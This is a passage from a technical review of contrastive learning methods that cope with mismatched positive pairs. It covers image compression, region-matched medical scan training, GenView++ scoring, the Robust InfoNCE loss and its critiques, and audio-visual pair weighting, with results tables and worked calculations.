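| Dataset | Accuracy without SVD | Best accuracy with SVD | Patterns kept for best accuracy | Accuracy with 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 20 of 32 | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.5% | 40.1% | 25 of 32 | 38.1% |
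| STL-10 | 71.5% | 73.1% | 90 of 96 | 67.5% |

The gains are small, and picking the best setting after seeing the accuracies overstates them. With 30 patterns kept on CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.7 points after 100 epochs and 0.4 after 500. In Wang and colleagues' repeated SimCLR runs on the same dataset, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so differences of this size could partly be chance. Compression is fast, though, taking about 100 seconds for all of CIFAR-10.

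It is also unclear whether compression works by reducing the labelling error. The theory assumes that discarding the weakest patterns does not raise this error, but removing fine detail cannot add the dog to a crop that missed it. Compression may instead help by removing details that both crops share and that the encoder could have used as a shortcut.

Results for the four augmentations in the earlier table offer some support for Chen and colleagues' explanation. Keeping 30 patterns raised accuracy by 0.3 points where the estimated labelling error was 27.9%, by 0.7 at 37.5%, by 0.5 at 42.1% and by 2.0 at 48.3%. The gain mostly grows with the labelling error, but four augmentations are too few to be conclusive.

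Chen and colleagues warn that compression may also lower λ, the connectivity of the graph. They argue this from the sum of the graph's eigenvalues but do not calculate λ for the photographs, so the size of any reduction is unknown. They suggest compensating with a longer output vector, because λ is the (k + 1)-th smallest eigenvalue, where k is the vector's length, and cannot fall as k grows. In CIFAR-10 tests with compressed images and the spectral loss, accuracy rose from 67.7% with 128 outputs to 69.1% with 1,024, then fell to 68.7% with 2,048. The bound does not predict that drop, and Chen and colleagues do not explain it.

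Generated images can also restore connectivity. With weaker augmentation on CIFAR-10, SimCLR reached 70.1% with neither remedy, 70.9% with generated images, 70.9% with compression that kept 30 patterns, and 71.2% with the best combination of the two. Compression therefore did about as well as generated images, with far less computation.

### Matching only the shared region of two scans

Two overlapping crops of a medical scan can contain different organs or tissues, and a loss that compares whole crops would still align their representations. *Consistent View Alignment Improves Foundation Models for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vaish, Meister and colleagues, 2025) restricts the comparison to the region that both crops contain.

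The method cuts two blocks of 160 × 160 × 160 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) from each scan, overlapping by 40% to 80% of a block, and records where the overlap lies in each. The encoder turns each block into a three-dimensional map of features. The method then crops each map to the overlap, resizes the two crops to the same grid and trains the encoder to make the features at matching positions similar. Each comparison is therefore between two views of the same tissue with different surroundings.

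Vaish and colleagues trained on 114,570 head and neck MRI volumes from 34,191 patients. They first trained a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction, and kept it as one baseline. They then continued training it in several ways. Another baseline, Contrastive MAE, added a contrastive loss on whole crops. One version of region matching replaced the simple similarity loss with a contrastive one.

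After training the networks on labelled scans, they tested segmentation, which marks the region of a lesion, on four datasets of brain tumours, brain metastases and strokes. The Dice score measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one, with 100 for a perfect match. The segmentation figures below are averages over the four datasets. The networks were also tested on telling people with autism from controls, where guessing scores 50%.

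| Second stage of training | Dice, convolutional network | Dice, transformer | Autism, convolutional network | Autism, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 66.8 | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| Matched regions | 70.5 | 67.1 | 60.1% | 55.8% |
| Whole crops (Contrastive MAE) | 71.2 | 67.4 | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| Matched regions and whole crops | 71.0 | 67.6 | 62.0% | 56.1% |
| Matched regions (contrastive) and whole crops | 71.2 | 67.6 | 57.2% | 55.6% |

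Vaish and colleagues conclude that region matching consistently improves segmentation, but they rely on each method's average rank across the datasets. The best version with the convolutional network had an average segmentation rank of 1.75 (1 is best), against 3.13 for Contrastive MAE, yet the average Dice scores of the two are practically equal. Vaish and colleagues warn that ranks exaggerate small differences, and on one tumour dataset all the convolutional networks were within 0.7 points of one another.

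The transformer results are slightly more favourable, with 67.6 for the combined methods against 67.4 for Contrastive MAE. These differences are so small that region matching may add little when training already includes a contrastive loss on whole crops. If the baseline also used crops with at least 40% overlap, its pairs may already have been mostly sound.

Contrastive MAE did better than region matching alone on the autism test, possibly because a diagnosis depends on the whole scan. Vaish and colleagues caution that this test is unstable and that many models fail to train on it.

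Vaish and colleagues entered the version that combines matched regions and whole crops in the SSL3D challenge at MICCAI 2025, a medical imaging conference. It came first among the transformers and second among the convolutional networks on four private segmentation datasets and three classification datasets. The method is competitive, but we can't tell how much region matching contributed because the challenge compared complete systems.

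### Scoring each pair

Overlap coordinates are useful only when both views are cropped from the same image. If a generator makes the second view, no region in it corresponds exactly to a region in the first, and it may show a different object. *Unifying Adaptive Generative Augmentation and Quality-Driven Supervision for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes GenView++, which generates new views and gives each pair a score that determines its weight in the loss.

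To score a pair, GenView++ passes both views through CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. It uses the main pattern of variation in CLIP's features to separate the likely foreground from the background. The score is

q = (similarity of the two foregrounds) − (similarity of the two backgrounds)

A pair of crops showing a dog and a blanket gets a low score because the foregrounds differ. Two nearly identical crops also get a low score, because their backgrounds match and the encoder has little to learn from them. The highest scores go to pairs that show the same object in different surroundings. Each pair's weight is proportional to e^q, where q is its score.

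This weighting only mildly reduces the influence of faulty pairs. Suppose a good pair has a foreground similarity of 0.9 and a background similarity of 0.3, while a faulty pair has 0.3 for both. Their scores are 0.6 and 0, so the faulty pair still gets e^-0.6, or about 55%, of the good pair's weight.

GenView++ is also designed to prevent faulty pairs when it generates the views. Its generator uses a description of the original photograph, and adding more noise to that description produces a more varied picture. If the object fills less than a fifth of the photograph, GenView++ adds no noise, because the object could easily disappear. If the object fills four-fifths or more, GenView++ adds the maximum.

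Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on ImageNet-100 with ResNet-18, using linear evaluation.

| Views | Accuracy without scoring | Accuracy with scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| Generated, without noise adjustment | 71.5% | 74.9% |
| Generated, with noise adjustment | 74.0% | 75.4% |

Scoring added 3.4 points with the generated views whose noise was not adjusted, where faulty pairs are likely to be more common, and about 1.4 points in the other two rows. Most of the total gain came from the generated views themselves. On the full ImageNet, the complete method raised the accuracy of MoCo-v2 with ResNet-50 from 67.5% to 70.0%.

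Some of these gains come from outside knowledge, because the generator and CLIP had both learned from large collections of other images, while the baseline saw only the training photographs. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by adding real images to a different baseline, MoCo-v3. Its score rose from 62.4% to 64.1% with 300,000 extra photographs of the same ImageNet classes, and to 65.6% with GenView++ and only 150,000 generated images. Extra images alone therefore do not explain the gain, but the comparison does not separate CLIP's contribution from the generator's.

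## Photographs cropped too small: a loss that resists faulty pairs

Unlike GenView++, which uses CLIP to measure how well two views match, Robust InfoNCE (RINCE; Chuang et al., CVPR 2022) needs no outside model. It uses the cosine similarities that InfoNCE already computes but reverses their effect, pulling well-matched pairs together more strongly than badly matched ones. This limits the damage from crops too small to show the object, but it also weakens the pull on hard positives.

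### A faulty pair as a wrong label

Chuang and colleagues treat contrastive learning as deciding whether two views belong together. Training labels every positive pair "yes" and every negative pair "no". If one crop shows a dog and its partner shows only a blanket, the two may have no more in common than crops of different photographs. In that case, the pair's "yes" label is wrong.

Research on wrong labels offers a remedy, the symmetric loss. Let a be the score that the model gives to a pair, with a high score meaning "yes". A loss is symmetric if, for every score,

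loss(a, yes) + loss(a, no) = c

where c is a constant. Now suppose that a share η (the Greek letter eta) of the labels is wrong. If the loss under the right label is ℓ, the loss under the wrong one is c − ℓ, and the average is

(1 − η)ℓ + η(c − ℓ) = (1 − 2η)ℓ + ηc

With 20% of the labels wrong, the average loss is 0.6ℓ plus a constant, so the scores that minimise ℓ also minimise the average. The same scores minimise both as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. At exactly half, the average is the same for every score, so the model learns nothing.

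The logistic loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, is not symmetric, because its values for the "yes" and "no" labels add up to 1.39 at a score of 0 but 5.01 at a score of 5. A confident score therefore produces a large loss whenever the label is wrong, and training can lower the average loss by fitting the wrong labels.

Chuang and colleagues instead use an exponential loss, −e^a for "yes" and e^a for "no", so the two always add up to zero. They also proved a guarantee for cases where the chance of a wrong label varies from pair to pair, but it is weak. If that chance is at most 40%, the trained model's loss on correct labels is at most 5ε + 4B, where ε is the best achievable loss and B is the largest possible value of e^a. At a temperature of 0.5, B is 7.4. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" pairs, ε cannot go below about −3.6, so the limit is at least 11.4. No model's loss can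 exceed 7.4, so the guarantee excludes no model in that case.

### The formula and its two settings

In the notation used for InfoNCE, s is the cosine of the positive pair, s₁ to sₘ are the cosines of the m negatives and t is the temperature. RINCE is

loss = −e^(qs/t)/q + [λ(e^(s/t) + e^(s₁/t) + … + e^(sₘ/t))]^q / q

The engineer chooses q and λ (lambda), both above 0 and at most 1. A higher λ gives more weight to the negatives, while q moves the loss between two extremes.

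At q = 1 the formula simplifies to

loss = −(1 − λ)e^(s/t) + λ(e^(s₁/t) + … + e^(sₘ/t))

This is a sum of separate exponential losses, one for each pair, so it is fully symmetric. InfoNCE cannot be split this way because its gradient for the positive pair also depends on the negatives.

As q approaches 0, RINCE approaches InfoNCE plus the constant log λ. Chuang and colleagues proved that the gradients converge too, so training with a very small q is practically the same as training with InfoNCE. Switching between the two losses requires changing one line of code.

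Supervised learning with wrong labels has a similar loss, the generalised cross-entropy (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. It becomes ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and the mean absolute error at q = 1. RINCE can be written as (λ^q − p^q)/q multiplied by the total score raised to the power q. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes two ways for such losses to resist wrong labels. The mean absolute error shrinks the gradients of examples that the model gets wrong, since their labels may be corrupt. The unhinged loss keeps larger gradients on examples that the model already gets right. RINCE at q = 1 is closer to the unhinged loss, because its pull is strongest on pairs that the encoder already matches well.

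### Which pairs pull hardest

Differentiating RINCE gives the strength of the pull between the two views. Leaving out the factor 1/t, which is the same for every pair, the pull is

e^(qs/t) × (1 − λ^q × p^(1 − q))

where p is the softmax probability of the positive pair. For q near 0 this is 1 − p, the InfoNCE pull. At q = 1 it is (1 − λ)e^(s/t), which grows with the cosine and ignores the negatives.

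The table uses the earlier example with ten negatives at cosine 0 and a temperature of 0.2, and sets λ to 0.01, the value Chuang and colleagues used for images.

| Cosine of the positive pair | InfoNCE | RINCE, q = 0.1 | RINCE, q = 0.5 | RINCE, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 8.6 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

InfoNCE still gives the badly matched pair the larger gradient, but RINCE at q = 1 gives the well-matched pair a gradient about 55 times as large as the other's. The ratio between the gradients matters more than their absolute sizes, because optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps.

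At q = 0.1 the badly matched pair still has a slightly stronger pull than the good one. With a thousand negatives at cosine 0 instead of ten, the pulls at q = 0.1 are 1.46 for the good pair and 1.05 for the bad one, so even a small q is enough to reverse the order in a large batch.

Temperature has a larger effect. At q = 1, the ratio between the pulls at cosines 0.9 and 0.1 is e^(0.8/t), which is about 55 at a temperature of 0.2 but only about 5 at 0.5. A loss with the same q can therefore slightly favor good pairs in one system and almost ignore difficult ones in another.

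At q = 1, the push on each negative depends only on that negative's cosine similarity to the view, so a faulty pair doesn't strengthen the push as it does under InfoNCE. Both losses push hardest on the negatives closest to the view.

### Small crops and wrong labels on CIFAR-10

Chuang and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10 by deliberately making some crops too small. After SimCLR's usual augmentation, they cropped each image again with probability η, the noise rate, to a fifth of its area, or about 14 pixels across. They trained SimCLR with a ResNet-50 encoder for 500 epochs at a temperature of 0.5 and measured linear evaluation accuracy.

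| Noise rate | InfoNCE | RINCE, q = 0.5 | RINCE, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| 0.2 | 89.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.3% | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| 0.6 | 84.5% | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| 0.8 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 71.0% | 71.5% | 72.7% |

At a noise rate of 0.4, InfoNCE's accuracy fell from 91.14% to 87.33%. RINCE with q = 1 reached 89.01%, recovering a little under half of the drop. With no extra cropping, RINCE with q = 1 was slightly worse than InfoNCE, as expected if it neglects useful hard positives. RINCE with q = 0.5 did better than InfoNCE even without extra cropping, perhaps because ordinary crops already produce some faulty pairs.

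The noise rate differs from the share of faulty pairs. If each view has its own chance of the extra crop, a rate of 0.4 leaves at least one small crop in 64% of the pairs, but many of these pairs are probably still useful. Chuang and colleagues expected most such patches to be too small to share any information, yet an encoder trained with the extra crop applied every time still reached at least 71% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. The experiment mixes faulty pairs with hard positives in unknown proportions, which may be why RINCE did not recover more.

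RINCE was not very sensitive to λ. Values from 0.01 to 0.4 gave accuracies between 90.6% and 91.8% without extra cropping and between 89.4% and 89.9% at a noise rate of 0.4.

A second experiment directly tested the comparison with wrong labels. The positive pairs were different photographs with the same label, and Chuang and colleagues swapped labels between similar classes, such as cat and dog, with probability η/2. At η = 0.8 (a 40% chance of a swap), InfoNCE fell from 93.4% to 87.1%, while RINCE with q = 1 fell only from 93.0% to 91.6%. At η = 1, the chance of a swap is 50% and the symmetric loss should lose its protection. RINCE with q = 1 dropped to 88.2%, while InfoNCE stayed at 87.1%.

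In both trained models, pairs with low cosines tended to be visibly mismatched crops, which supports using the cosine to detect faulty pairs. InfoNCE gave mismatched pairs higher cosines than RINCE did and sound pairs slightly lower ones, as expected from its stronger pull on faulty pairs.

### ImageNet and graphs

On ImageNet, Chuang and colleagues replaced the loss without adding any noise, so the only faulty pairs came from ordinary cropping. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.0% with q = 0.1, and MoCo-v3's rose from 73.8% to 74.2% with q = 0.6. The 69.3% is SimCLR's published score. When Chuang's group ran SimCLR themselves, it reached 68.9%, 1.1 points below the result with the new loss.

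These scores date from 2022 and are now useful mainly for comparing two losses on the same system. Even then, SwAV, a method that groups images into clusters, scored higher in the same comparison, at 75.3%. A gain of about a point is also modest if 15% of ImageNet crop pairs show different things. Many of those mismatches may be harmless or useful, in which case discounting them would help little.

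Chuang and colleagues also tested the loss on videos with sound and on graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The graph augmentations removed points, changed links, hid attributes or kept only part of the graph. With q = 0.1, accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.9% on a set of social networks, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on three sets of molecules and proteins, which is within the variation between runs. RINCE still outperformed InfoNCE when they raised the share of altered points and links from 10% to 60% on the two datasets most sensitive to augmentation.

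### What the theory covers

InfoNCE is linked to mutual information, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much true pairs differ from random ones. This divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, not on distance, so it can be large even when the difference is slight, provided it is reliable. Chuang and colleagues argue that an encoder can then rely on a small, accidental regularity in the faulty pairs.

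The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability has to move and how far, so tiny differences add little to it. Chuang and colleagues proved that, at q = 1, the negative of the RINCE loss is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of true pairs and random pairs. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on that distance.

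They then extended the theory to faulty pairs, assuming that each positive pair is faulty with probability η and that a faulty pair consists of two views drawn independently. The floor still applies to the sound pairs, with the constant multiplied by 1 − η.

The effect of this noise model is easy to work out for q = 1. Write A for the average of e^(s/t) over sound positive pairs and R for its average over random pairs. The average loss is

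(1 − λ)(1 − η)(R − A) + [λ(m + 1) − 1]R

Faulty pairs affect the loss only through the factor 1 − η. If λ = 1/(m + 1), the second part vanishes, and faulty pairs scale down the whole loss without changing which encoder minimises it. If λ is larger, they weaken the pull between true partners relative to the push between random views, but they never add a pull in a wrong direction.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise*, derived the same value of λ from the general condition that the loss on random pairs, averaged over the data, must be the same for every encoder. RINCE meets this condition at λ = 1/(m + 1), and InfoNCE does not meet it. Cui and colleagues criticise the original justification because it borrows a theory about matching predictions to labels, whereas a contrastive loss matches one example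 to another. When they tested four values of λ on CIFAR-10, 0.09 was best, which they match to 1/11. That implies ten negatives, surprisingly few for the batches of 512 images in their main experiments.

The appendix of Chuang and colleagues requires a much larger λ when there are faulty pairs, about 0.29 for 510 negatives and η = 0.4. This appears to come from mistakenly multiplying the term for faulty pairs by the number of negatives, m. Without that factor, any λ above 1/(m + 1) is enough, so their usual 0.01 works with 100 or more negatives.

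The theory applies only at q = 1, while the ImageNet runs used 0.1 and 0.6. The constant in the bound contains e^(1/t)/t, which is about 15 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 740 at 0.2, so the floor can be very low. The noise model also describes real crops poorly, because two crops of one photograph share its lighting and camera and so are not independent draws, even when they show different things. The shared lighting could raise their cosine and so weaken the discount. Chuang and colleagues leave other kinds of noise to future work. Randomly wrong labels fit the model better, and RINCE's gains there were also larger.

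### Noisy pairs would get more weight

The theory gives no guarantee against noisy pairs, whose views share the same interference. This interference makes the views dependent, so it could produce a large Wasserstein distance just as a shared dog could.

The formula suggests that RINCE would make matters worse, but Chuang and colleagues did not test this. Suppose that two views of a sleep recording full of interference have a cosine of 0.95, while two views of a clean recording have a cosine of 0.7 because augmentation has changed them. At a temperature of 0.2, RINCE with q = 1 pulls about 3.5 times as hard on the noisy pair as on the clean one. At the same temperature, InfoNCE with ten negatives at cosine 0 pulls only about a third as hard on the noisy pair as on the clean one (0.08 against 0.23).

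How much this matters depends on the cosines the encoder gives the two kinds of pair. If both are near 1, RINCE at q = 1 treats the pairs almost alike. The danger arises when the interference survives augmentation better than the signal does, as fixed noise patterns often would. RINCE would not help with the random-bits shortcut either, since every pair contains it.

### The price in hard positives

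RINCE down-weights a hard positive as much as a faulty pair with the same cosine similarity. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploration (learning from hard pairs) and exploitation (relying on pairs the encoder already matches). They recommend q between 0.1 and 0.5 as a compromise.

Cui and colleagues found much greater harm. They used photographs with the same label as positive pairs and gave some photographs random wrong labels. Their baseline was SupCon, which is InfoNCE with same-label pairs. In Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs, about 40% of the labels are wrong even without deliberate changes.

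| Dataset | Wrong labels | SupCon | RINCE | SymNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 55.6% | 80.3% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 68.1% | 44.4% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 25.4% | 39.0% | 39.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 0% | 56.2% | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 80% | 28.2% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| Clothing1M | about 40% | 62.5% | 43.3% | 65.2% |

RINCE lost only 6 points on CIFAR-10 when 80% of the labels were wrong, while SupCon lost 37. But with clean labels, RINCE trailed SupCon by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 20 on the other two benchmarks. On Clothing1M, the only dataset with natural errors, it trailed by 19 points.

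Chuang and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, 93.3% for RINCE at q = 0.5 against 93.4% for InfoNCE. Temperature may explain much of the disagreement. Both groups used q = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, but Chuang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.5 and Cui and colleagues to 0.1. Ignoring the bracket in the pull formula, which changes little here, a pair at cosine 0.9 gets about twice the pull of a pair at cosine 0.1 at the higher temperature and about 55 times at the lower. Cui and colleagues also used a smaller network, fewer epochs and, on CIFAR-10, a learning rate for RINCE that was a fiftieth of SupCon's, so tuning could account for some of the gap. The results at least show that settings taken from one experiment can greatly reduce accuracy in another.

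Cui and colleagues' loss, SymNCE, adds a second term to InfoNCE that gives extra weight to the most similar of several positives. It does not have that drawback on clean labels, but RINCE still did far better on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (Jeong and Hero, 2025) addresses the same weakness by changing the target. Wrong labels distort the class average towards which SupCon pulls each example, so the paper proposes alternatives such as the median. These methods need several positives for each view. Ordinary crop training provides only one, so there are no better positives to compare with a suspect one.

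### Later tests without labels

*Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* compares RINCE with InfoNCE on pairs made by augmentation, including harsher augmentation meant to produce mismatched views. Accuracies are averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and augmentation | InfoNCE | RINCE | GCA-UOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.01% | 93.27% | 93.50% |
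| CIFAR-100, standard | 71.09% | 71.63% | 72.16% |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 73.01% | 71.91% | 74.09% |
| CIFAR-10, extreme | 82.03% | 82.60% | 83.18% |
| CIFAR-100, extreme | 62.54% | 63.55% | 63.62% |

RINCE was slightly ahead on both CIFAR datasets and about a point behind on ImageNet-100. Under extreme augmentation, its advantage grew from 0.5 to 1.0 points on CIFAR-100 but shrank from 1.3 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. A loss that works by discounting faulty pairs should help most when augmentation is extreme, so the gains on CIFAR-10 may come partly from something other than resistance to faulty pairs.

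The same paper extends RINCE by treating a batch as a table, with a row for each first view, a column for each second view and the strength of each match in the cells. InfoNCE scales each row to add up to a fixed total. The extension scales rows and columns in turn until both add up to fixed totals, which stops one view from being the best match for many others. This raised RINCE's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 71.91% to 73.44% and changed its CIFAR scores by less than half a point.

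GCA-UOT goes further by penalizing deviations from the fixed totals instead of forbidding them, so a view without a good partner need not be fully matched. It had the highest accuracy in all five rows of the table, but its lead over RINCE on the CIFAR datasets was at most 0.6 points.

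## Videos with unrelated sound: judging pairs by agreement

The frames and soundtrack of a video clip give two views without any augmentation. A clip of someone playing the drums makes a good positive pair because the drums are both visible and audible. But people often replace the original sound with music or narration, which makes the pair faulty before training starts, so better augmentation cannot fix it.

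Morgado, Misra and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Robust Audio-Visual Instance Discrimination*, give a weightlifting video with background music as an example of unrelated sound. They trained one encoder on pictures and another on sound, using InfoNCE to match each clip's pictures with its own soundtrack. The cosine between the encoders' two output vectors for a clip then gave a rough measure of agreement. Clips with a high cosine tended to have sound that fitted the pictures, and those with a low cosine were mostly faulty pairs. They used the cosine to give suspect pairs less weight for the rest of training.

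Noisy pairs should be less of a problem in videos than in heart or brain recordings, because interference in a microphone rarely affects the camera.

### From cosine to weight

The weight of a pair depends on where its cosine s falls among the cosines of all the pairs:

w = 0.25 + 0.75 × Φ( (s − c) / (0.71σ) )

σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the cosines, and c is a midpoint that the engineer chooses. Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the midpoint. The numbers 0.25 and 0.71 follow from the settings that Morgado and colleagues used in their main experiments. The training loss is the weighted average of the pairs' InfoNCE losses.

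In the table, the midpoint is one standard deviation below the average cosine, which would suit a dataset in which about 16% of the pairs are faulty.

| Cosine of the pair | Weight |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.94 |
| One below | 0.63 |
| Two below | 0.31 |
| Three below | 0.25 |

No weight falls below 0.25, so even the worst pairs still affect the encoders, and the effect can be large because InfoNCE pulls hardest on badly matched pairs. Morgado and colleagues used a temperature of 0.07 and 1,024 negatives. With those settings, if the negatives all have a cosine of 0, a faulty pair at cosine 0.1 gets about 22 times the pull of a good pair at 0.7. Weighting the faulty pair by 0.25 and the good pair by 1 reduces that to between five and six times. RINCE at q = 1 goes further and pulls harder on the better-matched pair.

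The weights also depend on the average and spread of the cosines, so some pairs always get a low weight, even if every soundtrack matches its video.

### Why the weights come late

Cosine similarities from untrained encoders are unrelated to whether the sound fits the video, so weights based on them would discount pairs more or less at random. Morgado and colleagues therefore trained with ordinary InfoNCE for a 400-epoch warm-up and applied the weights only for the next 200 epochs. They also trained the unweighted baseline for the extra 200 epochs.

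During the warm-up, the encoders learn from faulty pairs as well as good ones. The resulting cosine similarities can still be useful, for much the same reason that small-loss selection works on wrong labels. Drums sound alike in thousands of clips, while randomly chosen soundtracks have no consistent relationship to their pictures, so the encoders can learn the regular combinations and fit the random ones poorly.

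However, dubbing sometimes follows a pattern. If many weightlifting videos have the same kind of loud music, the encoders can learn that combination, and these pairs will get high weights. Whether that is harmful depends on the later task, as it did with mugs and tables in crops of kitchen scenes. The music might help an encoder recognise weightlifting in similar videos, but not in videos of a quiet gym.

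### Related clips among the negatives

Training on sound and pictures also produces what Morgado and colleagues call faulty negatives. If a batch contains two weightlifting videos, InfoNCE pushes the pictures of one away from the sound of the other, although both videos show the same activity. InfoNCE pushes hardest on the most similar negatives, which are also the most likely to be related.

Their remedy is to soften the InfoNCE target, which is ordinarily 1 for a clip's true partner and 0 for everything else. The soft target gives half of the total to the true partner and spreads the other half over all the clips according to how closely related they seem. The force on each candidate is proportional to its target minus its softmax probability.

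Suppose the second weightlifting video has a share of 0.08. With a target of 0, InfoNCE pushes it away with strength 0.08. A soft target of 0.05 reduces this push to 0.03. If its share were only 0.02, the same soft target would pull it closer with strength 0.03.

Morgado and colleagues compared four ways to estimate which clips are related:

- Bootstrapping uses the model's existing predictions, from pictures to sound and from sound to pictures.
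- Swapped prediction uses the predictions of the opposite encoder, so the sound of a clip determines the targets for its pictures.
- Neighbour prediction compares pictures with pictures and sound with sound, so a dubbed soundtrack cannot affect the picture comparison.
- Cycle-consistent prediction extends swapped prediction by favouring clips whose own sound and pictures agree.

After training, Morgado and colleagues fine-tuned the picture encoder to recognise human actions on two labelled video datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. Accuracy on UCF-101 was 68.0% with plain InfoNCE, 69.2% with bootstrapping, 70.0% with swapped prediction, 70.3% with cycle-consistent prediction and 70.5% with neighbour prediction. Cycle-consistent prediction did slightly better than the others on HMDB-51, and the team adopted it.

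With targets based on the true action labels, UCF-101 accuracy was 73.6%. This is more an upper reference point than a fair comparison, because the labels directly identify which videos show the same action.

### Adding mismatched soundtracks

To measure the harm from faulty pairs, Morgado and colleagues took 50,000 videos from Kinetics-400, a collection of human action clips, and replaced the soundtracks of 10%, 25% or 50% of them with unrelated audio. The collection already contained an unknown number of mismatches, so the true shares of faulty pairs were higher.

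Accuracy with plain InfoNCE fell as the share of replaced soundtracks grew. The weighted loss was more accurate than plain InfoNCE in nearly all the comparisons, by wider margins when more soundtracks were replaced. It also beat an "oracle" that gave every altered video a weight of 0 and all the others a weight of 1. Morgado and colleagues attribute its advantage over the oracle to mismatches in the original videos, which the weighted loss could discount but the oracle gave full weight.

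Morgado and colleagues set the weighted loss's midpoint c using the known share of replaced soundtracks. In practice, an engineer would not know that share and would have to estimate it by trial or by inspecting videos. But accuracy did not change much when the researchers varied the midpoint.

With no replacements, the gains from weighting and soft targets were modest:

| Training loss | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
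|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Weighted pairs | 69.7% | 40.1% |
| Soft targets | 70.3% | 41.5% |
| Both | 71.6% | 41.9% |

Soft targets helped more than weights, so related negatives may have done more harm than dubbed sound in this collection. The gains were smaller in a larger test with a bigger network, where the full method scored 85.6% on UCF-101 and 55.0% on HMDB-51, against 84.9% and 54.7% for an earlier method that also reduces the harm from faulty negatives.

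### RINCE on videos

Chuang and colleagues tested RINCE on the same problem. The loss needs no separate weights, but they found that training was more stable if q rose steadily from 0.01 to 0.4. At 0.01 the loss is almost the same as InfoNCE, so the schedule works as a gradual warm-up.

On Kinetics-400, replacing InfoNCE with RINCE raised accuracy from 57.8% to 61.6% on HMDB-51 but only from 88.6% to 88.8% on UCF-101. The network and training settings were the same, so the gains come from the change of loss. It is unclear why accuracy rose 3.8 points on one test and only 0.2 on the other.

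Chuang and colleagues also list scores of 55.0% and 85.6% for the method of Morgado and colleagues, but these can't be compared fairly with RINCE's much higher scores. Morgado and colleagues used frames 112 pixels wide and batches of 512 clips, while RINCE used frames 224 pixels wide and batches of 4,096. Chuang and colleagues list the older scores as results for 224-pixel frames.

The second test used ACAV100M, a large collection of ordinary online videos with background music, dubbing and studio narration. Chuang and colleagues trained on samples of different sizes and measured accuracy on UCF-101's first standard split.

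| Training videos | InfoNCE, 150 epochs | InfoNCE, 200 epochs | RINCE, 150 epochs | RINCE, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 72.4% | 72.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |
| 50,000 | 76.1% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| 100,000 | 78.8% | 78.6% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| 200,000 | 80.1% | 79.9% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| 500,000 | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.8% |

Chuang and colleagues report that InfoNCE stopped improving and then got worse after epoch 150, while RINCE kept improving. They attribute this to InfoNCE overfitting to faulty pairs, but the results provide little support for that explanation. InfoNCE lost only about 0.16 points with either 100,000 or 200,000 videos, and it was still improving with 500,000. RINCE also lost 0.4 points with 20,000 videos.

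RINCE's overall lead over InfoNCE is better established. RINCE was ahead at every sample size after 100, 150 and 200 epochs, and it was more accurate after 100 epochs than InfoNCE was after 200. After 200 epochs, its lead was smallest, at 0.4 points, with the largest sample of videos.

### Weights from the model they train

Both methods are partly circular, because the model's cosine similarities determine how much weight each pair gets, and those weights then affect what the model learns. If the encoders fail to link a rare sound with its source, the pair gets a low weight, so the encoders learn less from the examples that could have corrected them.

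Morgado and colleagues checked how often the weights were wrong. They watched 100 videos picked at random from the 10,000 that the model rated most likely to be faulty. Sixty-seven were clearly mismatched and nine clearly were not. The other 24 had a narrator, and connecting the speech to the pictures would require understanding the words. These are hard positives, because the narration may describe what the pictures show.

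So about a third of the sampled videos were not clear mismatches. The check covered only the most suspect videos, and it does not show how many faulty pairs kept a high weight. Clips of quiet actions may also get low weights by mistake. The trained encoder was good at retrieving other videos of harps, drums and squash, which have long, distinctive sounds, but poor at retrieving videos of hugging and eating cake. Weak agreement in such clips may only mean that the action makes little noise.

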